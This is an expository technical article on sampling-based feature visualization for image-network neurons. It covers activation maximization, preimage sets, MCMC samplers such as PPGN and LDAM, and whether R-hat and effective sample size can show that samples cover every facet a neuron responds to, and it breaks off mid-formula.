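# Knowing when a sampling-based feature visualization has explored enough of what a neuron responds to

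## What is being sampled, and what would count as enough?

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what one part of an artificial neural network responds to by producing inputs that make it respond. Researchers use it mostly on networks that process images. These networks pass an image's pixel values through successive layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. A feature is the part a researcher chooses to visualize, which can be one neuron, a channel (the same neuron repeated at every position in the image) or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons' outputs). Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Some papers, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), use "feature" only for a part that matches a concept people can recognize. Under the wider definition, a neuron may match one concept, several or none,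 and a visualization should help to determine which.

Most feature visualizations consist of one image or a handful. Sampling-based methods draw many using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes each image by randomly modifying the previous one. Statisticians have standard checks for whether an MCMC run is long enough, mainly R-hat, which compares several runs, and effective sample size, which adjusts the number of draws for the similarity between successive ones. Whether these checks can also show that the images cover everything the neuron responds to depends on the distribution the sampler draws from and on what "cover" means.

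### How a single image misleads

The older approach is activation maximization: find the one input that makes the activation as large as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to work by Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009. The method starts from a random image x, computes how a small change to each pixel would change the activation f(x), moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

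x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x), the gradient, is the list of those pixel-by-pixel effects, and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this rule. Without further constraint, the rule usually produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable, so researchers add a second score R(x), which is higher for more natural-looking images, and maximize f(x) + λR(x) instead. The number λ sets how much realism counts relative to activation.

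Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), give an example of how a clean image can mislead. They optimized an image for unit 143 in a middle layer (mixed4a) of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The result had two eyes and only downward-curving edges, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images together, with an added penalty for resembling one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, but they all had fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responds to fur texture, though they included one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

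In that case the single image suggested too narrow a concept. A single image can also leave out an unrelated concept. For unit 55 of a later layer, mixed4e, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars. A feature's facets are the kinds of input that activate it and that people would consider distinct. Nguyen and colleagues cite a face unit with at least two facets, human faces and lion faces.

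Nguyen and colleagues report that running the optimizer again from other random images often produces similar results, so this is a poor way to find what else a neuron responds to. Penalizing similarity between the images works better, but it doesn't show when the search is finished. Olah and colleagues also warn that this penalty can add unrelated things, such as eyes, to the images.

The maximum is also not typical of the neuron's normal activity. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes optimized images for a channel inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The channel normally has activations of 3 to 5, but the optimizer drove it to 14.3. The optimized images mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while the real examples for that channel were dogs, cats and bears.

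### The preimage set

An obvious response is to ask for all the inputs that activate the feature to a given degree. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, define this collection, the preimage set, as every valid input x with

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are activation levels that the researcher picks. "Valid" means that pixel values lie in the permitted range, say 0 to 1, and that the image looks natural.

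The choice of activation range can greatly affect which images a method produces. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán examined a neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, number 197 in the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Their method produced mostly human faces at activations between 170 and 200, and dog faces with fur between 260 and 300. Activation maximization pushes activations toward the upper range, so it would tend to show the dogs. Because their method uses an optimizer that pushes images apart, not an MCMC sampler, the result shows that both facets exist but not how common each is.

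For one kind of neuron nobody needs to sample at all. Suppose the neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1. Its activation is σ(w·x + c), with weights w and a constant c. Suppose also that an input is valid whenever its pixels lie between 0 and 1, with no demand for realism. Since σ always increases, the activation is at least z₁ exactly when

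w·x + c ≥ σ⁻¹(z₁) = ln(z₁ / (1 − z₁))

The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The preimage set is the part of that half-space inside the cube of permitted pixel values. With two pixels, both weights equal to 4, c = −4 and z₁ = 0.9, the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.55. The preimage set is then a small triangle in the bright corner of the unit square, covering about a tenth of its area.

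Any blend of two images in that triangle is also in the triangle, so the set cannot split into separate pieces. For a neuron in a deep network, the set of natural images that activate it strongly is not guaranteed to be connected, because activation depends nonlinearly on the pixels. No formula describes this set, and human faces and dog faces may lie in separate regions with only low-activation or unnatural images between them.

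### From a hard set to a soft target

A set only sorts inputs into members and non-members. A sampler needs a target distribution, which states how probable each input should be. One option keeps the hard boundary: take the distribution of natural images and discard everything below the threshold. The more common option has no boundary. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, sampled from

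p(x) ∝ exp((f(x) + λR(x)) / T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two images. Making all the probabilities sum to 1 requires a constant that nobody can compute.

The factor exp(λR(x)/T) is the prior, the part of the target that makes realistic images more probable regardless of their activation. The temperature T controls how strongly the combined score affects an image's probability. If one image scores 2 points above another, it is 7 times as probable at T = 1, 55 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 4. As T approaches 0, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring image, so activation maximization is the zero-temperature limit of sampling. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* to explain why activation maximization produces images so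 unlike typical ones.

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the soft form. Among all distributions with a required average activation, the one that departs least from the natural-image distribution p₀(x), as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to p₀(x)exp(βf(x)), where β ≥ 0 corresponds to 1/T. A hard threshold with the same average activation departs further, and its samples tend to cluster just above the cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. The difference was modest in a two-dimensional toy problem. With average activation matched at the highest level tested, 1.9% of the hard target's samples lay within 0.05 of its threshold, compared with 0.8% of the soft target's. Their more practical evidence comes from features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, where human and AI raters found the soft target's images clearer than those of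 activation maximization.

The two soft formulas respond differently to changes in temperature. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, β multiplies only the activation, so lowering it to zero gives ordinary natural images. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, T also divides the prior, so raising it gives noisy, unnatural images.

A drawback of the soft target is that it no longer treats all members of the preimage set alike. In the CaffeNet example, the dog faces score at least 60 points above the human faces. At T = 1, other things being equal, a 60-point gap makes a dog face e⁶⁰ times as probable as a human face. A sampler can therefore match its target perfectly and still almost never show part of the preimage set. At T = 30, the same gap makes a dog face only about 7 times as probable. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*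 (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in a method that examines only a neuron's strongest responses, which may miss concepts that appear at moderate activation.

The prior can also hide images the neuron responds to, so "everything the neuron responds to" always means everything that the chosen prior leaves reasonably probable. For a linear neuron without the logistic step, f(x) = w·x + c, and the simple prior R(x) = −½‖x‖², which penalizes large pixel values, the target is a Gaussian centered on w/λ, with variance T/λ in every pixel. Jiang and colleagues point out that the peak is the neuron's weights, rescaled, which makes a useful test of a sampler. But with the two-pixel weights above and λ = 4, the center falls on the corner (1, 1) of the permitted square, and at least three quarters of the draws lie outside the square. Stronger priors, such as a generative model trained on photographs,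 avoid this problem but introduce another bias. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the model.

### Drawing from the target

A color image of 227 by 227 pixels, the size CaffeNet takes, has 154,587 numbers in it. Nobody can list the possible images or compute the constant in p(x). MCMC avoids both problems by building a chain, a sequence of images each made from the one before. One widely used rule is the Langevin step:

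x′ = x + η∇log p(x) + √(2ηT)·noise

In this formula, p is the target at temperature 1, so ∇log p(x) is ∇f(x) + λ∇R(x), and the unknown constant drops out. The noise is an independent standard Gaussian number for each pixel, and it allows the chain to move downhill as well as uphill. Without it, the step is activation maximization with a realism term.

The temperature appears only in the noise term. *Sampling with Shielded Langevin Monte Carlo Using Navigation Potentials* (Zilberstein, Segarra and Chamon, 2025) states that this step samples p(x) raised to the power 1/T, which is the soft target given earlier. Dividing the gradient by T and leaving the noise at √(2η) gives the same target, and *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018) gives both forms. Changing both the noise and the gradient would sample at temperature T².

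A distribution is stationary for a chain if an image drawn from it still follows it after one step. The target distribution is only approximately stationary for the Langevin step, with an error that shrinks as η does. For the linear neuron, the draws should have variance T/λ, but the chain settles at a variance of (T/λ)/(1 − ηλ/2), which is about 5% too large when ηλ = 0.1. Some samplers remove the error by rejecting a fraction of the steps.

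A chain with the right stationary distribution can still represent it poorly in a finite run. The chain usually starts at an image that is very unlikely under the target distribution, so researchers discard the early draws as burn-in. How well the remaining draws represent the target depends on mixing, which is how quickly the chain moves through the whole distribution and its position stops depending on where it began.

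Mixing is slow when the target has several modes. A mode is a region of high probability that a chain seldom leaves, and its basin is the set of starting points from which a chain ends up there. In *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) mapped such regions for neural networks trained as probability models of images. They found an enormous number of peaks, clustered into a much smaller number of large regions. Chains move easily among the peaks in a cluster but very rarely between clusters, so each cluster acts as a single mode for a sampler. Images within a cluster looked alike, so different facets plausibly usually occupy different modes, although one facet may well contain several.

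In *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025) tested a Langevin sampler on a target with two Gaussian modes, one holding two thirds of the probability and the other one third. Once the modes were far enough apart, or the dimension high enough, each chain stayed in the mode where it started. Repeated runs then gave identical but wrong estimates of the two shares. Grenioux et al. caution against reading that agreement as a success.

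### Three senses of coverage

"The samples cover the preimage set" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

- Presence: every facet appears at least once among the samples.
- Proportion: each facet appears as often as its share of the target's probability.
- Averages: quantities computed from the samples, such as the mean activation or the fraction of images with eyes, are close to their true values under the target.

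MCMC was designed to estimate averages. A facet's share is also an average, of a quantity that equals 1 inside the facet and 0 outside. Getting every average right would therefore guarantee the right proportions and the presence of any facet of appreciable size, but getting one particular average right doesn't guarantee either.

In *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures*, Monmarché (2026) similarly divides the sampler's work into finding the modes, sampling within each, and estimating their relative weights. He writes that practical MCMC samplers are usually efficient only at sampling within a mode. His method corrects the weights after the run, but he states that it cannot recover a mode the run never found. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) also distinguishes modes that a sampler never enters from modes it enters too rarely. It gives the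 example of a sampler that finds a mode holding 40% of the probability but puts only 1% of its draws there.

The claim "this neuron detects only X" denies that the neuron detects any second concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if changing those activations alters the model's behavior with respect to both. One clear image of something other than X is enough to put the claim in doubt, however rare such images are, though showing that the second response affects behavior takes a separate experiment. To support the claim, the samples must include every facet the neuron responds to. Accurate proportions matter only for weaker claims such as "this neuron detects mostly X", which depend on the prior and the temperature as much as on the neuron.

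Presence is also the hardest of the three to certify. Grenioux and colleagues note that an exhaustive search for modes is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. No finite sample can rule out a facet of arbitrarily small probability. A claim that samples could support has to specify a probability threshold, such as "no other facet holds more than 1% of the target", along with the activation range and the prior.

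### A running example

Suppose a neuron has two facets, A with 90% of the target probability and B with 10%. A second network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. One coordinate of the embedding separates the facets, with mean 0 in A, mean 6 in B, and standard deviation 1 in each. The neuron's activation has mean 50 and standard deviation 2 in both facets. The true mean of the coordinate over the whole target is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

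| Where the draws fall | Presence | Proportion | Mean activation (true value 50) | Mean coordinate (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | fails | fails | 50 | 0 |
| Half in A, half in B | holds | fails | 50 | 3 |
| 90% in A, 10% in B | holds | holds | 50 | 0.6 |

The mean activation is correct in every row, including the one where a researcher would look at the images and wrongly report that the neuron detects only A.

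If the draws were independent, the chance of missing B in n draws would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 44 draws. Estimating B's share with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 900 independent draws. But successive images in a chain are not independent, and neither figure applies to a chain that starts in A and has not yet crossed into B.

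## How have neurons' preferred inputs been sampled, and when did researchers stop?

Several research groups have published methods for collecting many inputs that activate one neuron. Most of these methods stopped after a preset number of clusters, steps or images, and one let the user decide when to stop. People then looked at the images to judge whether they were varied enough. No published study appears to have computed R-hat or effective sample size on inputs sampled for a feature. A more basic problem is that, with the published settings, some of the samplers did not draw from the distribution in their own formulas.

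### Starting from clustered photographs

Activation maximization tends to end at similar images even from different random starts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore used real photographs to choose the starts:

1. Collect photographs that activate the neuron. A neuron in the network's output layer stands for a class, such as "bell pepper", and for these they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. For a neuron in an inner ("hidden") layer, they took the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000 images, that activated it most.
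2. Pass each one through the network and record the outputs of an inner layer, often several thousand numbers.
3. Compress these to two numbers per photograph, so that similar photographs lie close together on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of groups.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
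6. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages.

With k = 10, visualizations of the bell pepper neuron showed a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those of a "grocery store" neuron showed both rows of produce and the front of a shop. Neurons had noticeably different facets only from the third layer on, and the differences grew in later layers.

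The method stops after producing one image for each of k clusters. Nguyen and colleagues set k to ten and noted that a user could choose more or fewer. K-means returns ten clusters whether the neuron has two facets or thirty, so ten images are not evidence of ten facets, and they don't rule out an eleventh. Rare facets are especially easy to miss, because a starting image needs 15 photographs and a rare facet may have fewer. For hidden neurons, keeping only the top 2% of photographs before clustering can also remove a facet that activates the neuron moderately. Because the method has no target distribution, it cannot measure the proportions of different facets. At best, it reveals facets that the photographs already contain.

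### Ten chains of 200 steps

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the chosen starts with a Markov chain. Their method, PPGN, does not change pixels directly. The chain moves through codes, lists of 4,096 numbers that a network called the generator turns into images. The generator learned to do this by reconstructing photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Each code it learned from was the output of a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Because the generator learned to produce realistic images, it acts as part of the prior. Each step changes the code h as follows:

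h ← h + ε₁(D(h) − h) + ε₂∇log p(y|h) + ε₃·noise

D is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes. If the training noise has a small standard deviation σ, D(h) − h is approximately σ² times the gradient of the log prior, so the ε₁ term moves the code toward more typical codes. The ε₂ term raises p(y|h), the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen neuron y for the image made from h. The ε₃ term adds independent Gaussian noise to each entry of the code.

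Nguyen and colleagues reported the versions that didn't work. A chain run directly in pixel space changed only slightly over hundreds of steps, and its images became blurry. An earlier method without the learned prior produced good images, but each chain kept producing nearly the same one, and runs from different starts often reached the same mode. In the final version, a single chain moved from an image of one planetarium to an image of a visibly different one.

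To judge diversity, they ran 10 chains of 200 steps for a neuron, which gave 2,000 images. They discarded every image the classifier gave a probability below 0.97, picked 400 of the rest at random, arranged them on a grid by similarity and inspected them by eye. They also judged mixing by eye, using strips of successive images and videos.

For a hidden neuron in AlexNet that earlier work had labelled a face detector, the images this procedure produced included human faces, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. Few people would have thought to look for the houses.

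However, the 2,000 images are much weaker evidence about what is missing. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that successive images in a chain are often correlated, and for another comparison they kept only the last image of each chain. If every chain stays in the facet where it begins, ten chains sample only ten starting facets, some possibly repeated, however many steps they take. The probability that all ten miss a facet whose basin contains a tenth of the starting points is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

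The 0.97 filter can also remove facets that a chain did visit. For a hidden neuron, the probability comes from a softmax, which converts the activations of all channels at the same position into shares that add up to 1. If an image activates another channel as much as the chosen one, the chosen channel's share is at most 0.5, so the filter discards the image however strongly it activates the chosen neuron. For example, if a face channel and a fur channel both respond strongly to dogs, the filter could discard the dog images.

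### Waiting for the activation to settle

Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization (LDAM), the 2018 method of Jiang and colleagues, works on pixels and needs no generator. It starts from random noise and repeats two updates:

v ← γv + β(∇f(x) + λ∇R(x) + σ·noise)

x ← x + v

Here v is a velocity that keeps a fraction γ of the previous movement (momentum), β is the step size and σ is the noise level. The realism score R is either a penalty on large pixel values or the output of a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

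Jiang and colleagues considered calculating the length of the burn-in but found that this would take too much computation, so they waited until the activation had passed a threshold and become stable. The user then watches a live animation and stops when satisfied.

A stable activation shows that the chain has reached a region where the neuron responds strongly, but not how many such regions there are. In the running example, the mean activation is 50 in each of facets A and B, so it settles once the chain reaches either facet and looks the same whether or not the chain ever reaches the other.

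Jiang and colleagues wrote that trying different starting images doesn't guarantee covering the space of activating images, and that MCMC does, "although without precise time bounds." They appeal to a limit theorem that, under suitable conditions, the fraction of steps a chain spends in any region approaches the region's probability as the number of steps goes to infinity. A chain could therefore run for a million steps and still have reached only one facet out of five.

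The theorem also requires a fixed target, and LDAM often doesn't have one. Users can change the temperature and the weight of the prior while the chain runs. The discriminator's gradient can also be on a very different scale from the activation's, so LDAM rescales it to a standard size at each step. The rescaled gradient is generally no longer the gradient of the score in the formula. Jiang and colleagues also observed that a heavily weighted discriminator kept the chain stuck on one type of image, so they lowered the discriminator's weight during exploration.

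LDAM often displays a running average of the sampled images, over 200 frames in the ImageNet experiments, because single samples are noisy. Jiang and colleagues used these averages to look for several modes at once. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the average for the "4" neuron had a single dark vertical stripe. After they averaged the network's weights over the last five rounds of training, the neuron's average image had many such stripes, which they interpreted as several modes. That interpretation is reasonable, but an average includes only images the chain visited. Averaging two different facets might also produce an image that resembles neither and fails to activate the neuron.

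### Pushing images apart

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán objected that PPGN was very slow, that its samples were not diverse and that it gave no control over the activation. Their own method is not MCMC. It searches for codes c₁, …, cₙ that maximize

Σ ‖E(G(cᵢ)) − E(G(cⱼ))‖², with z₁ ≤ f(G(cᵢ)) ≤ z₂ for every i

The sum runs over all pairs of images. G is PPGN's generator, and E converts an image into an embedding of 4,096 numbers from a late layer of CaffeNet. Solving this for hundreds of images at once needs too much memory and time, so they took two shortcuts. They first optimized ten "seed" images from random starts and stopped as soon as all ten were inside the activation range, which took about four minutes. They then took single gradient steps that pushed the images away from each other and from the preceding batch, keeping every image that was still inside the range, until they had 500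 images after about 85 steps.

They compared this to a random walk, but the steps have no noise and no target distribution. R-hat and effective sample size therefore don't apply, and the proportions of different kinds of image are not informative. As with PPGN's ten chains, all 500 images come from ten starting points.

Controlling the activation revealed more of the preimage set. For the face neuron, the images changed from human to dog faces at higher activation. For CaffeNet's "volcano" neuron, some images showed only lava flowing through water, with no volcano. For the "toilet paper" neuron, the activation-controlled images showed packaged rolls in different numbers and wrappings, while the PPGN images generated for comparison mostly showed unwrapped rolls, alone or on a holder. This is fairly direct evidence that PPGN runs could miss or underrepresent a kind of input, although the comparison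 displayed only ten images per method and did not restrict the PPGN images to the same activation range.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also reported a number for diversity, the mean distance between the embeddings of pairs of images:

| Neuron | Inverse-set sampler | PPGN |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon (a thistle-like plant) | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The advantage is between 16% and 22%. But the optimizer increases the squared distance in this same embedding, so the comparison mostly confirms that the optimizer works as designed.

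### Why a diversity score is not coverage

Even an independent diversity score would not measure coverage. Suppose a neuron has three facets, and that one coordinate of the embedding places their images at 0, 5 and 10. Two sets of six images then compare as follows:

| Where the six images lie | Facets present | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0, three at 10 | 2 of 3 | 6.0 |
| Two at 0, two at 5, two at 10 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 |

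The set that misses a facet scores higher. The sum of squared distances favors it even more, 900 to 600. On this line, an optimizer that fully maximized that sum would put half the images at each end and leave out the middle facet. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán stop their optimizer early, which should weaken the effect, but the objective still doesn't reward finding a facet that lies between two others.

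Some variation is also unrelated to facets. For one channel described in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, optimization produced butterfly shapes under one setting and noise under two others, and the noise differed with the random seed. A score based on pixel distances would count that noise as variety.

A low diversity score can still be informative if there is something to compare it with. Nguyen and colleagues measured the structural similarity between pairs of images from the same class, where a lower value means more variety. Similarity averaged 0.10 for real photographs and 0.23 for PPGN's images, which they acknowledged were substantially less diverse. Such a comparison can show that a sample is too uniform, but not that it is complete. The comparison is also harder to make for a hidden neuron, because nobody has a complete collection of the inputs that activate it.

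### Visualization in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work has returned to optimization, and its stopping rules are as simple as before. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* sets a maximum number of gradient steps. The method in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* takes 100 steps from each of five seeds. Its developers judged the results by eye because, they note, there is no accepted metric for how well people can interpret an image.

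*DEXTER* (2025) searches over words instead of pixels, optimizing a text prompt so that the images Stable Diffusion generates from it activate a chosen neuron. Rerunning Stable Diffusion on the finished prompt would give new images, but presumably only of the kinds the prompt describes, so coverage depends on whether one prompt can describe every facet of what the neuron responds to.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) optimize an image until its activations inside the network have nearly the same distribution as those of 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. For a hidden neuron, the references are the image patches that activate it most. In each channel, the researchers sort the activations for the new image and for the references, then reduce the difference between the two lists. For hidden neurons, they also weight each activation by an estimate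 of how much it contributes to the chosen neuron, so that a background that merely accompanies the object has less influence.

Each reference set gives one kind of picture, so they handle several facets by clustering the references first, much as multifaceted visualization did nine years earlier. In the network ResNet50, this separated burritos from dog bodies for one channel, and submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a kind of songbird) for another. For three ImageNet classes, they divided the training photographs into ten clusters and made one image per cluster. They report that the images covered diverse modes within each class. They again chose the number of clusters themselves, and they assessed coverage only within the photographs they had supplied.

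Görgün and colleagues also tested how many references the method needs. They used 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 photographs per class and measured how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, recognized the class. The rate rose from 57.6% with 5 references to 66.6% with 50, and was 65.7% with 100, so they concluded that about 50 suffice. This is a sensible stopping test for image clarity, but it does not test for missing facets. Another of their experiments suggests that a minority facet could easily be lost. When they contaminated the references with 20 images from outside the class, CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned the resulting images to the original class 99.9% of the time. If a neuron's minority facet had a similar share of an unclustered reference set, the result might look like a slightly poor image of the majority facet.

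In 2026, Zhou and colleagues returned to an explicit probability distribution with their soft target, but their practical evidence was that raters found the images clearer.

### The temperature the samplers actually used

For the methods that do claim to be MCMC, one can check the claim against the published settings. PPGN and LDAM both take steps of the form

x ← x + a∇log p(x) + s·noise

where a is the weight on the gradient and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The Langevin step at temperature T has a = η and s = √(2ηT). Squaring the noise gives s² = 2aT, so

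T = s² / (2a)

As long as the steps are small, a chain with these settings samples p(x) raised to the power 1/T, whatever its designers intended.

| Sampler | Gradient weight a | Noise s | Temperature s²/(2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN in pixel space | 10⁵ | 25.6 | 0.003 |
| PPGN with a separate code prior | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| PPGN, final version | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| LDAM without momentum | β | βσ | βσ²/2 |

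For PPGN, a is the weight ε₂ on the classifier's gradient. At a temperature of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, a code whose log probability is higher by 10⁻⁹ is e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times as probable, so sampling is in practice optimization. In the final version, the noise is usually too small to change the code at all. A typical entry of the code is around 10, and double-precision numbers near 10 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁷ to such an entry leaves it unchanged.

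The noise is still far too small when judged against the prior instead. The prior's weight ε₁ is 10⁻⁵, which gives temperatures of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻³⁰ if the autoencoder's training noise has standard deviation 1. One intermediate version of PPGN used much larger noise, with standard deviation 1 on the code. It mixed slightly faster than the final version but gave worse images.

Nguyen and colleagues knowingly departed from standard sampling. They wrote that a proper sampler needs noise but that a tiny amount gave better and more diverse images, and they noted that setting the gradient and noise weights separately is equivalent to changing the temperature. They also argued that stochastic gradient descent adds some randomness of its own. It does in training, where each gradient comes from a random batch of data, but during sampling with the final version the networks are fixed, so the same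 code should always give the same gradient.

The final version probably kept moving from image to image because its steps were not small. The temperature formula is accurate only for small steps, and a gradient weight of 1 may be large. For the linear neuron, the chain's variance is twice what it should be when ηλ = 1, and at ηλ = 2 the chain no longer settles. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, removing the learned prior stopped the movement, while adding noise made the images worse without reliably speeding up the mixing. The movement therefore seems to have come from large steps along two different gradients, one for the prior and one for the classifier. Such a path can pass through many different images, but there is no reason to expect it to visit facets in proportion to their probability.

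Samplers normally correct for large steps with an accept/reject rule. After each proposed step, the sampler calculates how probable the new image is compared with the old one and how likely the reverse step would be, and it keeps the old image with a probability that depends on both. PPGN omits this rule. The calculation needs the prior itself, but PPGN's autoencoder approximates only the prior's gradient. Even with the prior, the sampler would have rejected practically every step at PPGN's settings. If the gradient has length 0.01, undoing a step takes a random displacement of about 0.02, which is 2,000 standard deviations when the noise is 10⁻⁵.

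Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, kept the accept/reject rule. They sampled an image generator's input codes, which had a simple Gaussian prior, so the prior probability of each code was easy to calculate. One sampler added the rule to the Langevin step. Its basic noise term, √(2α) for a gradient weight of α, corresponds to a temperature of exactly 1. The other sampler was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the code a random velocity and follows the gradient for several steps before each accept/reject decision. Both produced realistic images without the limits on code values that the optimization method needed in short runs.

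Sampling took 6,000 iterations, compared with 200 for optimization, and Xu and colleagues list slow convergence as a limitation. They sampled images of whole classes, not of hidden neurons. They too stopped after a fixed number of iterations. Their chains also departed from the textbook algorithms, because they reduced the step sizes during the run and, in the Langevin sampler, the added noise as well. They used a discriminator to score how natural the images looked. Optimization with limited code values scored better than either sampler without those limits (an average log probability of −6.00, against −9.79 and −7.96). The Langevin sampler scored best (−5.53) when Xu and colleagues applied the same limits after the accept/reject step, but resetting code values at that point changes the distribution that the chain samples.

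LDAM has a different fault. It multiplies its noise by the step size β, so its temperature is βσ²/2 and changes with the step size. With σ = 10, a step size of 0.02 gives a temperature of 1, and a step size of 0.002 gives 0.1. Momentum multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − γ) but doesn't remove the dependence on β. Jiang and colleagues describe step sizes that typically shrink in proportion to (b + t)^(−μ), where t counts the steps, b is a constant and μ is between 0.5 and 1. Unless the user raises σ to compensate, the temperature falls as the chain runs.

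This undermines the guarantee of coverage. If a dip of depth Δ in the score separates two modes, the number of steps needed to cross it grows roughly like e^(Δ/T). When T falls as a power of the step count, crossings become rare so quickly that their expected total is finite even in an infinite run, and the chain eventually stays in one mode. Jiang and colleagues let the user control both settings, so a careful user could hold the temperature constant. But a user who reduces the step size to explore more finely will also lower the temperature, perhaps without realizing it.

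### What R-hat could mean for these chains

R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a high value normally suggests that the chains have not yet converged to their common target. That interpretation fails for chains at almost zero temperature. Around a peak of ordinary sharpness (curvature 1), a chain at temperature 5 × 10⁻¹¹ has a standard deviation of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. Two chains that end 0.01 apart, a difference that would probably be invisible in the image, are more than 1,000 standard deviations apart. R-hat would be enormous, but it would show only that the optimizer stopped at two slightly different places. Running the chains for longer would not help, because neither has enough noise to leave its peak.

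Agreement between chains would not be reassuring either. If every chain climbed to the same peak, R-hat could be close to 1, because nearly all the probability at that temperature is at the highest peak. The chains would have converged, but to the same answer that activation maximization gives. For LDAM with shrinking steps, the chains could agree at every step while cooling together, so a good R-hat would not refer to any single distribution.

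The closest published case seems to be that of Nijkamp, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *MCMC Should Mix*. They did compute R-hat on chains of images, but the images came from a model of a whole dataset, not from a target built around a feature. Their model has the form

p(x) ∝ exp(f(x)) q(x)

where q is a flow model, a network that converts Gaussian noise z into an image by reversible steps, and f is a second network that corrects q's errors. Chains that move through pixel space, they write, tend to get trapped in local modes. They therefore ran the chains in the space of z, where the target is

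p(z) ∝ exp(f(g(z))) q₀(z)

with g the conversion from noise to image and q₀ the Gaussian distribution of the noise. They ran 64 chains for 2,000 steps, discarded the first 400 and compared R-hat for chains in z with R-hat for chains in pixel space. They also measured how strongly successive samples were correlated, which they regard as a weaker test, and inspected the chains by eye. They concluded that the chains in z mix well and move between modes of the image distribution, although they conceded that the quality of the images was poor.

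This formula has the same form as the soft target p₀(x)exp(βf(x)), so one could replace Nijkamp and colleagues' correction f with a neuron's activation multiplied by β. This would give a feature sampler with a known target and temperature, and R-hat would have its usual meaning. The chains may or may not still mix, however. In the original model, f only adjusts a distribution that q already describes fairly well, so the target in z stays close to a single Gaussian. A neuron that responds strongly to two unrelated kinds of image could give the target two separate peaks, and a large β would make it harder for the chains to move between them.

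## What do R-hat and effective sample size measure?

R-hat and effective sample size (ESS) are calculated from numbers, so a researcher first has to reduce each sampled image to one number, called the monitored quantity. This could be the neuron's activation or one coordinate of an embedding. R-hat measures how much the monitored quantity differs between chains, and ESS measures how precisely the chains estimate its average. Both calculations use only the draws, not the target distribution. The examples below monitor the embedding coordinate from the running example, because facets A and B cannot be distinguished by activation.

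### Comparing chains with each other

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992. Suppose a researcher runs M chains and keeps N draws from each after burn-in. Let ḡₘ be the mean of the monitored quantity in chain m, sₘ² its variance in that chain, and ḡ its mean over all the chains. In the form that Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, describe as the current standard, the calculation starts with two variances:

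W = (1/M) Σ sₘ²

B = (N / (M − 1)) Σ (ḡₘ − ḡ)²

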